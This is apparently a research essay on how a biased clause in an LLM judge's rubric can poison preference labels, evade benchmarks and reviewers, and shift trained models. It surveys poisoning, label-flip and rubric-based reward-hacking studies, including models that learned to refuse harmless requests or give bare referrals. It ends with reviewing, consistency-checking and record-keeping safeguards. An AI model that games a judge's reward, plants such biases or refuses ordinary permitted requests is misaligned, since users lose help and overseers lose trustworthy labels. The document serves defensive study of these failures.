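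In the same project, two rounds of revision each added what was in effect a topic-specific clause. One capped the score for code with memory leaks on the server, and the other capped it for code with unclosed event subscriptions in the user interface. Both rules were sensible, since the judge had been giving high scores to code with these defects. Exact matches rose from 24 to 25 out of 54 after the first revision and fell from 24 to 23 after the second. These changes were too small for the developer to tell from the overall figure whether either rule had worked on the code it was meant for.

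Optimising a rubric can also work for most content but fail on one kind that needs a different sort of judgement. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) optimised scoring rubrics for ten exam items and nearly always improved on the starting version. The exception was an item that asked scorers to judge how critical a stance the student had taken. The optimiser kept refining lists of elements to look for, which turned a judgement about the whole answer into a counting exercise. Scoring on that item got worse in two of the optimised versions, though the average over the ten items would still have gone up.

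The model that rewrites the rubric also has its own tendencies. Chen and colleagues cite research in which model-written rubrics favoured surface features such as format and length and neglected unstated requirements such as feasibility and safety limits. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3 turned to brevity when Ding and colleagues asked it to fix a mixed set of errors. Developers who use similar models to revise their rubrics could introduce similar preferences, which would do the most harm on subjects where people want long answers.

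A developer who checks a rubric's overall score would catch some accidental damage. For example, *SPLICE* (2026) tuned judge rubrics to match human ratings and found that one simple method, which samples many versions and keeps the best, did worse than the hand-written seed rubric on validation data. This section is about cases in which the overall score does not drop.

Some rewordings will produce biased versions by chance. Suppose a rubric has to work on 50 small topics that the benchmark doesn't cover, and an innocent rewording changes agreement on each by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The worst-affected topic will typically lose about 11 points, but another will gain about as much, and the average over all 50 will barely change. An adversary can choose which topic suffers, but the rubric passes the developer's benchmark whether the bias is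 deliberate or accidental.

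## What does the bias do to the model trained on the labels?

Biased labels change the trained model's behaviour, at least when the bias covers most of the training data. Ding and colleagues trained models on labels from two of the rubrics their search had found. On target-domain prompts, a separate judge preferred these models to ones trained on seed-rubric labels in only about 40% of comparisons. No study seems to have repeated this experiment with a clause that affects 1% of labels. The closest evidence comes from research on poisoned training data, and its results vary a lot.

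### How flipped labels add up

In the paracetamol pair, Response A gives the limits and Response B only refers the user to a pharmacist. The DPO loss for this pair depends on the margin $m$, the expression inside $\sigma$ when A is the winner. The margin is positive if training has made A more likely relative to B than it was at the start. If the label favours A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and training pushes $m$ up with strength $1-\sigma(m)$. If it favours B, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-m)$ and training pushes $m$ down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The strengths add up to 1, so flipping the label changes the push on $m$ by exactly 1, whatever the model has learned so far. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that in log-linear models, a flip likewise shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. In more general models, the shift usually depends on the current parameters.

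Suppose that the training set contains many pairs like this one, and that the judge favours the referral in a share $q$ of them. If the model treats them all alike, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=1-q$. If the judge always follows the clause, then $q=1$ and $m$ keeps falling until training stops. If the judge often ignores the clause, the assistant would still learn to favour direct answers about doses, but less strongly than it would have without the clause. For example, if the judge follows the clause one time in six, the best value of $m$ is about 1.6.

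The model also generalises from what the flipped pairs have in common. If the winning responses are all referrals and all very short, the model could learn to refer, to be brief, or both.

### The training experiment in the drift study

Ding and colleagues took 20,000 existing response pairs from each domain and had Qwen3-14B label them twice, once with the seed rubric and once with the biased one. They then trained models with DPO on each set of labels. For helpfulness they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For harmlessness they used uncensored models of similar sizes, so that existing safety training wouldn't mask the effect.

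Each trained model wrote four responses to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain, and a reward model picked the best one. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the chosen responses from the two versions. For the larger models, the table shows how often the version trained on biased labels won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Training pairs | Test prompts | Ultra-Real | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
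| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so all eight figures are clearly below 50%, although the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs. The models trained on seed-rubric labels improved on the original models, while those trained on biased labels often did no better than the originals, or did worse.

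The helpfulness result partly reflects the instructions DeepSeek-V3 was given for comparing the responses. They list the same factors as the seed rubric, including the depth and detail that the biased rubric had dropped, so a model trained on the seed rubric's labels should do well. But Skywork, a reward model that doesn't use the rubric, also preferred the seed-trained models on target prompts, by a similar margin.

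The losses on benchmark prompts are more surprising, because the judge's agreement on both benchmarks had risen slightly under the biased rubrics. Ding and colleagues point out that agreement covers only a fixed set of comparisons, while training depends on the judge's preferences over all the training data. The harmlessness losses may have a simpler explanation. The harmlessness benchmark is Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker preferences, and Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers, like the biased rubric, probably often favoured evasive answers. DeepSeek-V3's instructions, however, put helpfulness first when a request is harmless. A rubric could therefore match the benchmark labels better and still produce a model that DeepSeek-V3 prefers less often. This can't be the whole explanation, because Beaver, a model that scores only safety, also tended to favour the seed-trained models.

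The changes in behaviour resemble what the biased rubrics reward. On helpfulness, the trained model gave one-token answers even when a short explanation would have been more useful. On harmlessness, it refused harmless requests or gave very short replies. This behaviour could come from flipped labels like the one for the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" One response was a no with an explanation of why cheating is unfair, and the other was just a no. The seed rubric favoured the explanation, while the biased rubric favoured the bare denial because it engaged less with the question. These are individual examples, and the study doesn't report how often the trained models behaved this way.

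The biased rubrics applied to whole domains. They lowered agreement on the target test data by 9.5 and 7.1 points, so they must have flipped at least those shares of the labels. If the training pairs were similar, the rubrics flipped at least 1,900 and 1,400 of the 20,000 training labels. A clause that applies to 1% of the pairs could flip at most 200 labels.

### Could 1% of the labels be enough?

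Data poisoning means corrupting part of a training set to change what a model learns. In many studies of it, the attacker writes new responses that contain whatever the model is supposed to say, but a rubric edit can only change which of two existing responses wins.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted pairs in the training data in which the winning response praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They trained a reward model on the pairs and fine-tuned the assistant on the winning responses. The reward model then preferred such responses to the original winners 80% to 95% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall.

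Mislabelled pairs are closer to what a clause produces. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) swapped winners and losers in existing pairs and added a trigger phrase, "What do you think?", to the prompts. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an even closer match, in which an attacker finds the pairs about one topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences for that topic. A clause would have the same effect by biasing the judge's labels.

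Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a true or a false claim, then upvotes the false one. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted examples of refusals on two subjects, self-harm prevention and harm reduction for drug users. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. In a separate DPO experiment, they planted responses expressing a negative view of AI.

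| Study | Change to the training data | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Planted praise or criticism | 1% to 4.6% of pairs | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Fu and colleagues | Swapped labels with a trigger phrase | 5% | Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points when the phrase was present |
| Hillel and colleagues | Upvotes for false financial news | About 1% | Model chose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34% |
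| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Planted refusals on two subjects | 2% | Model refused 82% to 100% of harmless requests on those subjects |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | Planted negative views of AI | 10% | 7% and 30% of answers about AI were negative, up from 1% |

In some settings, a small share of biased labels can be enough to change a model's behavior. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They got their 73% result even with 100 times as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while feedback on other subjects does little to push it back. The same would apply to the dose clause, which may affect only 1% of all labels but could affect nearly every label that teaches the model how to answer dose questions.

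The results for DPO are much weaker, however. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO in their experiment on a made-up animal, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. They call this comparable to their main method, although that method reached 51% to 65% on multiple-choice questions.

The DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests a reason. After training, their two models gave a higher probability to the planted response than to its rival in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs. The models had learned the preference but mostly didn't act on it in new answers. DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of the two responses, and a model can widen that gap by making the losing response less likely, without becoming likely to write the winning one. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the difference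 between 7% and 30% may not mean much.

The swapped labels in *PoisonBench* had a large effect even though most of its experiments also used DPO, and the trigger may be part of the reason. In its experiments with planted mentions of Tesla, the trigger "SUDO" raised mentions by 97 points in Llama-3-8B, while the more natural "please" raised them by only 7. A subject such as medicine doses comes up in many different wordings, so it may be harder for a model to pick out than a fixed phrase.

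Bare referrals are also easier to teach than false news, because most assistants can already write them. Hillel and colleagues saw a similar difference in open-ended answers. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, their model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers, but the same amount of poisoning didn't make it repeat false facts. A clause that flips a couple of hundred dose labels could therefore plausibly make bare referrals noticeably more common on dose questions, but these studies don't reliably estimate how much.

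### Training directly against a biased judge

If the judge scores new responses during training, the assistant can discover what the judge rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to watch this happen. They trained Qwen3-4B on the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+0.5\,b,$$

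where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers could see when the model began earning the bonus without doing the task any better.

They tested four features on two kinds of task: following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The table also shows an odds ratio from early in training, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

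| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model generally found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that in such cases ordinary training makes the feature more common before the model has learned to exploit it. This pattern comes from only six runs, and the two slowest both rewarded self-praise. Once exploitation began, the rewarded feature spread quickly in every run except the one for output format. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the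 other features.

Exploiting the bonus made the models worse at their tasks. Training with the unbiased judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a biased judge gave scores between 36.1 and 44.4. On a test of instruction following, training with the unbiased judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a biased judge lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3.

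A referral is easy to write and often appears in good medical answers, so a model would probably discover the dose clause fairly easily on dose questions. But the clause would apply to perhaps one prompt in a hundred, whereas the bonus in CHERRL was available on every prompt, so discovery would be slower.

The model might also learn to give the paracetamol limits and then suggest asking a pharmacist, which satisfies the clause and is better than a bare referral. Training on new responses could therefore end with useful answers that carry an unnecessary disclaimer. DPO on a fixed set of pairs is riskier, because if none of the responses combine an answer with a referral, the labels only teach the model to prefer referrals to answers. A clause that penalised giving any figures would penalise the combined answer too.

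### Does the bias stay on its subject?

A bias can stay narrow if the training data makes clear where it applies. In *PoisonBench*, swapped labels usually changed the targeted scores by less than 2% when the trigger phrase was absent. Wu and colleagues trained models to refuse on two subjects, and those models became more willing to answer other sensitive but harmless requests because they were trained to do so on the rest of the data. A bias this narrow would be hard to notice in general use.

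The bias won't necessarily stay within the topic the clause names. Fu and colleagues poisoned pairs whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which had never appeared in training, while 2020 and 2021 were unaffected. The model had learned something like "2024 or later". A model trained on labels made with the dose clause might similarly give bare referrals to questions about vitamin D or side effects, especially if the training set had few ordinary labels on those subjects.

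*Best-of-Venom* reports much wider spread. Some of its models mentioned the target in almost every answer, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. But the planted pairs used randomly chosen prompts, so nothing in the data limited the behaviour to one subject.

Labels may also carry a bias in ways that have no visible connection to its subject. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass traits to a neutral model through preference labels. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a favourite animal gave higher scores to strings of syllables that shared letters with the animal's name. Whether the preference reached the trained model depended on how it showed up in the scores. These judges got a general trait from a persona or fine-tuning, a bigger change than one conditional sentence, so it's unclear whether a clause would have any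 such effect.

### Does correcting the rubric undo it?

Deleting the clause doesn't change the labels the judge has already produced, or any model trained on them. The surest remedy is to relabel the affected pairs and repeat the preference training from the checkpoint saved before that training began. Relabelling takes little compute, but retraining may take a lot if the model is large.

Developers might instead continue training the biased assistant on new, correct labels. None of the studies above tested this after fixing a judge. The dilution result from Hillel and colleagues suggests that labels on other subjects would do little, since ordinary feedback mixed in during training barely reduced the poison's effect. Correct labels on dose questions should work much better. If biased training has lowered the margin $m$ on the paracetamol pair to −3 and the developer keeps the original reference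 model, a corrected label pushes $m$ back up with strength 0.95, almost twice the strength at the start of training. If the biased assistant becomes the new reference, $m$ is reset to 0 and the strength falls to 0.5.

There may also be too few direct answers left to reward. If the assistant now refers nearly every dose question to a pharmacist, most new pairs will contain two referrals and no direct answer for the corrected rubric to favor. Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar constraint on attackers. They concluded that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only if the assistant already produced the text the attacker wanted in more than about 5% of its samples. Developers could get around this by writing direct answers themselves or taking them from an older model.

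Training methods designed for noisy labels are unlikely to fix the problem on their own. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most of them address random errors or shifts in the data, not targeted flips. Random errors usually leave correct labels in the majority on each subject, but a clause can make most of the labels on its own subject wrong. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, swapped labels lowered helpfulness by 37.7 points with a variant of DPO built for noisy labels and by 37.2 points with ordinary DPO.

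## Would a reviewer reading the edit notice it?

A reviewer looking for bias will see what the dose clause does. But reviewers often check whether an edit is clear and complete, and a biased rubric can be both. When Ding and colleagues had evaluators compare biased rubrics with the originals, the evaluators preferred the biased ones.

### The blind comparison

The evaluator, a language model, saw a rewritten rubric and the seed rubric in random order, without being told which was which. It had to choose the one better designed for judging responses, and it repeated each comparison 30 times. The table shows how often the rewritten rubric won, as reported in the first version of the study.

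| Setting | Random Search | Few-Shot | TextGrad | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultra-Creative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full search's rubric for SafeRLHF-RMB won every time, even though it cut the judge's agreement on the target domain by 27.9 points. The current version of the study adds a second model evaluator and human judges, who also favoured the biased rubrics.

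Ding and colleagues conclude that badly specified rubrics can't explain the drift. The rubrics weren't sloppy, but the evaluator seems to have rewarded good structure. DeepSeek-V3 was told to write rubrics that were structured and detailed enough to guide consistent judging, and the evaluator was told to favour clear priorities and a procedure likely to give consistent results. The seed rubric for helpfulness is a single paragraph of general advice, so almost any rewrite under those instructions would probably beat it. The Random Search rubrics for helpfulness won every time too, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote them without seeing any reversed examples.

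Some of the evaluator's criteria also matched the bias. For helpfulness, a good rubric had to avoid favouring verbosity and generic filler, and a rubric that penalises unrequested additions would do well on that criterion. For harmlessness, it had to penalise any compliance with harmful prompts, which would help a rubric that favours plain refusals. An evaluator following these instructions could notice what the new rubric rewarded and count it as a strength.

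The 30 runs add less evidence than they seem to, because they only measure how consistently one evaluator judges one pair of texts. If a model prefers the same text in all 30, its underlying rate of preferring that text is probably at least 90%. With four settings, the experiment tested only four rubrics from the full search.

A real reviewer would also usually see the changes marked, whereas the evaluators saw two complete rubrics. The dose clause would appear as one added line, which is hard to overlook. Marked changes would help less with the rubrics from the search, because nearly every line is new. Even so, a reviewer could see that depth, creativity and level of detail had disappeared from the list of factors.

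The evaluators also had to judge which rubric was better, not which responses would lose under the new one or who would gain from the change. Under one rule in the Anthropic-SafeRLHF rubric, the judge considers the concrete risk of misuse and ignores ethical warnings and tone. This is sensible as a measure of quality, since a polite warning doesn't make dangerous instructions safe. A reviewer who asked which responses would lose might have thought of harmless questions like the one about cheating at games, where the biased rubric favored the bare "no".

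*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with rubrics that a model writes for a single query. A rubric may look plausible but still reward an optional style or penalise a valid alternative, so somebody has to check separately whether it is useful.

### A clarification or a change of substance?

Someone adding the dose clause might well call it a clarification. Weng and colleagues needed a strict test of whether a rewrite changed a policy's meaning, because their experiment depended on rewrites that didn't. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and implied threshold. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it preserved all six. The table adapts these points to a rubric for comparing responses and applies them to the dose clause.

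| Point | What the reviewer compares | Effect of the dose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How strongly a rule binds the judge | Accuracy and depth were factors to weigh, but "prefer" names the winner |
| Scope | Which content a rule covers | The general criteria stop deciding some dose questions |
| Exceptions | Where a general rule stops applying | There is a new one, for medicine doses |
| Burden of proof | What the judge assumes without evidence | No clear change |
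| Default rule | Which response wins a close call | Between equally good answers, the referral now wins |
| Implied threshold | How much risk justifies caution | Any dose question is now risky enough |

Reviewers could disagree about some of these rows, such as force, but the edit fails the check on the new exception alone. The edit changes the policy, even if its author calls it something else, because it changes which response wins the paracetamol pair.

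An edit can fail the check and still be good. OpenAI's separate rules for self-harm, for example, would have failed it. Many honest clarifications would also fail, because settling an ambiguity changes the verdict for anyone who had read the old text the other way. The check is most useful for sorting edits. If an edit preserves all six points, a reviewer only has to check the wording; otherwise, somebody has to decide whether the new policy is good.

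Nearly every topic-specific clause would fall into the second group. The few that wouldn't are clauses that repeat the general rule, such as an instruction to prefer accurate answers when the question is about doses. Even these may affect labels by drawing the judge's attention to accuracy on that topic. Moving an exception to the front of a policy passed the six-point check, but it changed some judges' verdicts more than any other equivalent rewrite did.

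It isn't clear how reliably people would catch a disguised change. Annotators rated 500 pairs of policies, and 97% of the rewrites intended to be equivalent passed at the first attempt. The researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. This shows that a model can usually reword a policy without changing its meaning. To find out how often annotators miss a real change, somebody would have to mix in edits that change the meaning but are written to look equivalent, and count how many the annotators pass.

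The check also takes a lot of work. Three people rating 500 pairs on six points make 9,000 judgements, and Weng and colleagues note that the effort grows in proportion to the length of the policy. Their software includes an automatic check that a rewrite is about the right length, differs from the original and contains the words for the verdict. A rubric with the dose clause added could easily pass this check because it doesn't compare meanings.

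### Looking for contradictions

Software can do a more demanding review by looking for rules that conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called VeriSpec and applies it to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

VeriSpec first splits the document into rules. Each rule $r_i$ has a condition $P_i$, a required behaviour $Q_i$ and an authority level $A_i$. The Model Spec already contained 279 tags, most of them marking individual principles, and the researchers used a coding agent to add 126 more, for a total of 405 rules. Each rule also keeps its context, meaning the examples, exceptions and guidance elsewhere in the document that affect how to read it. Two rules are inconsistent if

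$$\exists s:\; A_i=A_j \,\wedge\, P_i(s,C_{ij}) \,\wedge\, P_j(s,C_{ij}) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s,C_{ij}),Q_j(s,C_{ij})\big),$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the combined context of the two rules. In words, there has to be a possible situation $s$ in which both rules apply and no response can satisfy both, even after taking the context into account. The two rules must have equal authority, because the Model Spec already says that a higher-level rule beats a lower one.

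Comparing every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 comparisons, most between unrelated rules. VeriSpec therefore sorts the rules into 45 topics and combines the small groups, leaving 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. A language model, Claude Opus 5, examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a specific situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the context resolves the conflict.

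The system reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one confirmed case, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which will be fed into another program. The model has one rule to translate without comment and another to point out false premises. OpenAI's Model Spec team responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

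Xie and colleagues also tried simpler methods with the same model and the same number of attempts. Two of these methods, which the table leaves out, grouped rules by the document's own sections, and each method found one confirmed conflict.

| Method | Candidates | Confirmed | Total cost | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 | $11.12 |
| Same groups, but no required proof | 221 | 3 | $47.46 | $15.82 |
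| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 | none confirmed |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 | none confirmed |

These costs presumably cover running the models but not the reviewers' time, which makes the second method look better than it is. Its users would have to read and reject 218 false reports to find three real conflicts. Just asking a model to find problems in the whole document was cheap but found none. In one false report, the model flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it.

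That treatment of exceptions is right for finding contradictions, but it can miss biased clauses. To apply VeriSpec to a judge rubric, we can treat the required behaviour as a required verdict. The seed rubric requires the judge to choose the response that best answers the question, and the dose clause requires it to choose the referral. Both requirements apply to the paracetamol pair, and no verdict satisfies both. If the rubric doesn't specify which takes priority, VeriSpec might well report a conflict.

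Now suppose the editor writes that the best answer wins "except on questions about medicine doses", where the referral wins. If the judge had already been following the clause, its verdicts would stay the same. But the exception removes the contradiction, so VeriSpec should pass it. VeriSpec might not even compare the two parts, because its extraction rules keep a principle together with any qualification that narrows it.

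A consistency checker could even encourage such clauses. The easiest way to fix a reported contradiction is often to write an exception, and the editor has to choose which rule to override. In the dose example, an exception to either rule would pass the check, although one leads to useful answers and the other to bare referrals. A developer who relied on the checker would therefore catch clumsy clauses more often than carefully drafted ones.

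VeriSpec's list of rules may be more useful to a reviewer than its verdicts. The list includes rules on referring users to professionals, trusted people or emergency services, so a reviewer could compare a new rule about pharmacists with those and see whether it was unusually broad. Xie and colleagues didn't test this use.

### Questions about a clause

A reviewer has to decide whether an exception is justified, because the equivalence and consistency checks can't determine this. Five questions cover most of what the reviewer needs to know. Evidence supports some of them, and the rest are only reasoned advice.

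| Question | Answer for the dose clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What content does it select? | Medicine doses, with unclear edges such as vitamin D | Evidence |
| Which responses does it favour? | Those that refer the user to a professional, even if they don't answer | Evidence |
| What failure prompted it? | None recorded | Evidence that the recorded failure can be wrong |
| Why wasn't the general rule enough? | Not explained | Reasoned advice |
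| Would it be acceptable for a comparable topic? | Doubtful | Reasoned advice |

Reviewers have good reason to ask which content a clause selects, because judges often disagree about when a rule applies. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the rule that judges disagreed about most had no stated condition. A reviewer should therefore write down a few examples that the clause clearly covers, a few that it clearly doesn't, and a few that are uncertain. If two reviewers sort the examples differently, the judge may not sort them as the author intended.

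A reader can usually predict the direction of a clause's effect from its text. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, nearly every changed verdict moved in the direction the new text implied. The reviewer can make the prediction concrete by writing one pair of responses that differ only in the feature the clause rewards, and another pair in which the favoured response is worse in every other way. The dose clause looks fairly harmless when both responses give the limits and one also mentions a pharmacist, but much worse when the only response that mentions a pharmacist gives no limits.

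A reviewer who asks what failure prompted an edit also has to read some of the response pairs involved and decide whether the judge was wrong. The reversed examples that Ding and colleagues used and the software bug that Wahi described each led an optimiser to "fix" correct verdicts. In both cases, a reviewer who only asked for the reason would have received a list of apparent mistakes.

The fourth question is whether the clause is needed. Suppose someone justifies the dose clause by saying that the judge had been rewarding answers with invented doses. The seed rubric already covers accuracy, so the problem may be that the judge can't identify the correct doses. A better remedy might be to give it a reference source, or to penalise doses that don't match one. Preferring referrals would stop the judge from rewarding correct doses as well as invented ones. By contrast, OpenAI had a good reason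 to write its self-harm rules, because general instructions had led to the hotline problem.

To ask about a comparable topic, the reviewer can replace the subject and leave the rest of the sentence alone:

> For questions about bicycle brakes, prefer the response that refers the user to a mechanic.

Bad advice about brakes can also injure somebody, but most people would want an assistant to explain how to adjust them. If the reviewer would reject the brakes version, the author has to say what makes medicine different. One good answer may be that a wrong dose can do serious harm before anyone notices, but that better supports a rule about wrong or missing warnings than a preference for saying nothing about the dose. For political subjects, the obvious replacement is the opposing party or view.

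This replacement test can flag a good clause or miss a bad one. Some topics do need special treatment, so a clause that sounds absurd about brakes might be right about overdoses. And a reviewer who favours caution everywhere would accept both versions, even if both made the assistant less useful.

The questions also work better on some biased rubrics than on others. A reviewer who asked which responses the SafeRLHF-RMB rubric favours would probably have objected to its preference for plain refusals over explained ones. The brevity rules in the helpfulness rubrics are harder to catch because they don't single out a topic, so the reviewer has no topic to replace. To catch them, the reviewer would have to think of subjects on which people want long answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking these questions helps reviewers catch more biased clauses.

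### Change records and second approval

A reviewer can find out what prompted a clause only if someone remembers the reason or wrote it down. A useful change record would contain the old and new wording, the author, the date, the reason and the response pairs that prompted the edit. It would also name the people who approved the edit and list any objections they raised. This would give later reviewers the kind of drafting history that He and colleagues found missing from AI constitutions.

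If software wrote the edit, the record should also include how many versions it tried and how somebody chose between them. A reviewer can't tell from a rubric's text that an editor picked it as the most biased of 30 versions, but a reviewer who knows there were 30 can ask for the selection rule and the data behind it. In the drift study, the rule was to pick the version with the lowest agreement on the target domain, which would have revealed the attack immediately. A dishonest editor could lie, but would have to invent a selection rule that picks the same version.

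Developers also need to know which labels came from which rubric. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", a short report on a judge's stability that also gives the exact model version, the method for reading its verdicts and the date of the audit. A developer could keep similar details with every batch of labels, along with the full text the judge received. If somebody later discovers the dose clause, the developer can find the affected batches and relabel them. Saving the full text is safer than relying on a log of approved prompt edits, because such a log might not have shown that a code update brought back Grok's retired instructions in July 2025.

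Requiring a second person to approve each edit would at least prevent one person from changing a rubric alone, as an xAI employee did with Grok's prompt in February 2025. Any further benefit depends on the voting rule and the reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a bad clause. If a single objection blocks an edit, they will stop $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%, of bad clauses. If two of the three have to object, they will stop only about 22%. Weng and colleagues used the single-objection rule for their equivalence check. That rule also blocks more harmless edits. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of them, it will block about 14%.

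Reviewers are rarely independent, though. They read the same sentence and explanation, and often have similar training, so they tend to miss the same things. Several departments reportedly approved Meta's standards with the romance clause in them. The reviewers in the VeriSpec study each reached a verdict alone before discussing any disagreement, which at least keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. For a topic-specific clause, choosing a second reviewer who knows the topic would probably help more. A pharmacist would recognise the paracetamol limits as ordinary information printed on the packet, and could tell the developer which dose questions need a referral.

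## Which tests on the labels would expose the clause?

The most direct test is to run the judge on the same response pairs under the old and new rubrics, then sort the changed verdicts by subject to see whether they cluster in one. The dose clause would stand out in this test. Ding and colleagues tried more general safeguards on their biased rubrics, which mostly left the bias in place.

### Three safeguards in the drift study

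Ding and colleagues first added two or four correctly labelled examples to the judge's prompt. Next, they had three judges vote (Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B-it and DeepSeek-V3). Finally, they required the rubric to hold up on a second benchmark (SHP for helpfulness and RewardBench-Safety for harmlessness). The table shows how far, in percentage points, agreement on the target domain stayed below Qwen3-14B's agreement under the seed rubric.

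| Safeguard | Ultra-Real | Ultra-Creative | SafeRLHF-RMB | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| Correct examples | 9.0 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 7.1 |
| Vote of three judges | 5.8 | 4.1 | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| Second benchmark | 4.3 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 4.8 |

The examples helped very little, even though the table gives the better result of the two prompt lengths. With Gemma-3-27B-it on Ultra-Real, two examples lowered target agreement from 58.3% to 51.2%. None of the examples came from the target domain, which probably explains much of this. A correct verdict about paracetamol would contradict the dose clause, unlike one about boiling an egg, but somebody would have to suspect the dose questions before choosing that example.

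The second benchmark helped in three settings but not in the fourth, SafeRLHF-RMB. There, the rubric behind the 27.9-point loss easily passed the extra check, with agreement on the second benchmark rising from 86.9% to 89.2% for Qwen3-14B and from 80.0% to 91.9% for DeepSeek-V3. A developer who added this benchmark would have become more confident in a badly biased rubric. The researchers also only chose again from the rubrics they already had, but an attacker who knew about the second benchmark could include it in the search.

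In every setting, the three judges' combined vote matched the reference labels less often than the best judge did alone. Voting cancels mistakes that judges make separately, but it failed here because all three received the same biased rubric, which pushed them towards the same mistake.

Voting could even increase the damage from a narrow clause. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each is right on 75% of dose pairs under the seed rubric but 40% with the dose clause. The majority is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, which is 84% under the seed rubric and 35% with the clause. The clause therefore lowers the panel's accuracy by 49 points, compared with 35 for a single judge, because voting amplifies whichever answer most judges already favour.

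### What agreement among judges can certify

Real judges aren't independent, even when nobody has slanted the rubric. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors coincide. Their main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was $\rho=0.21$. They estimate the effective number of judges as

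$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, these three judges from three companies are worth about 1.4.

Some of the agreement among judges comes from the prompt text they share. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement among three of them was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.57 when the researchers removed the grading regulation from the prompt. A grading regulation may be meant to increase agreement, but a biased clause could also increase it.

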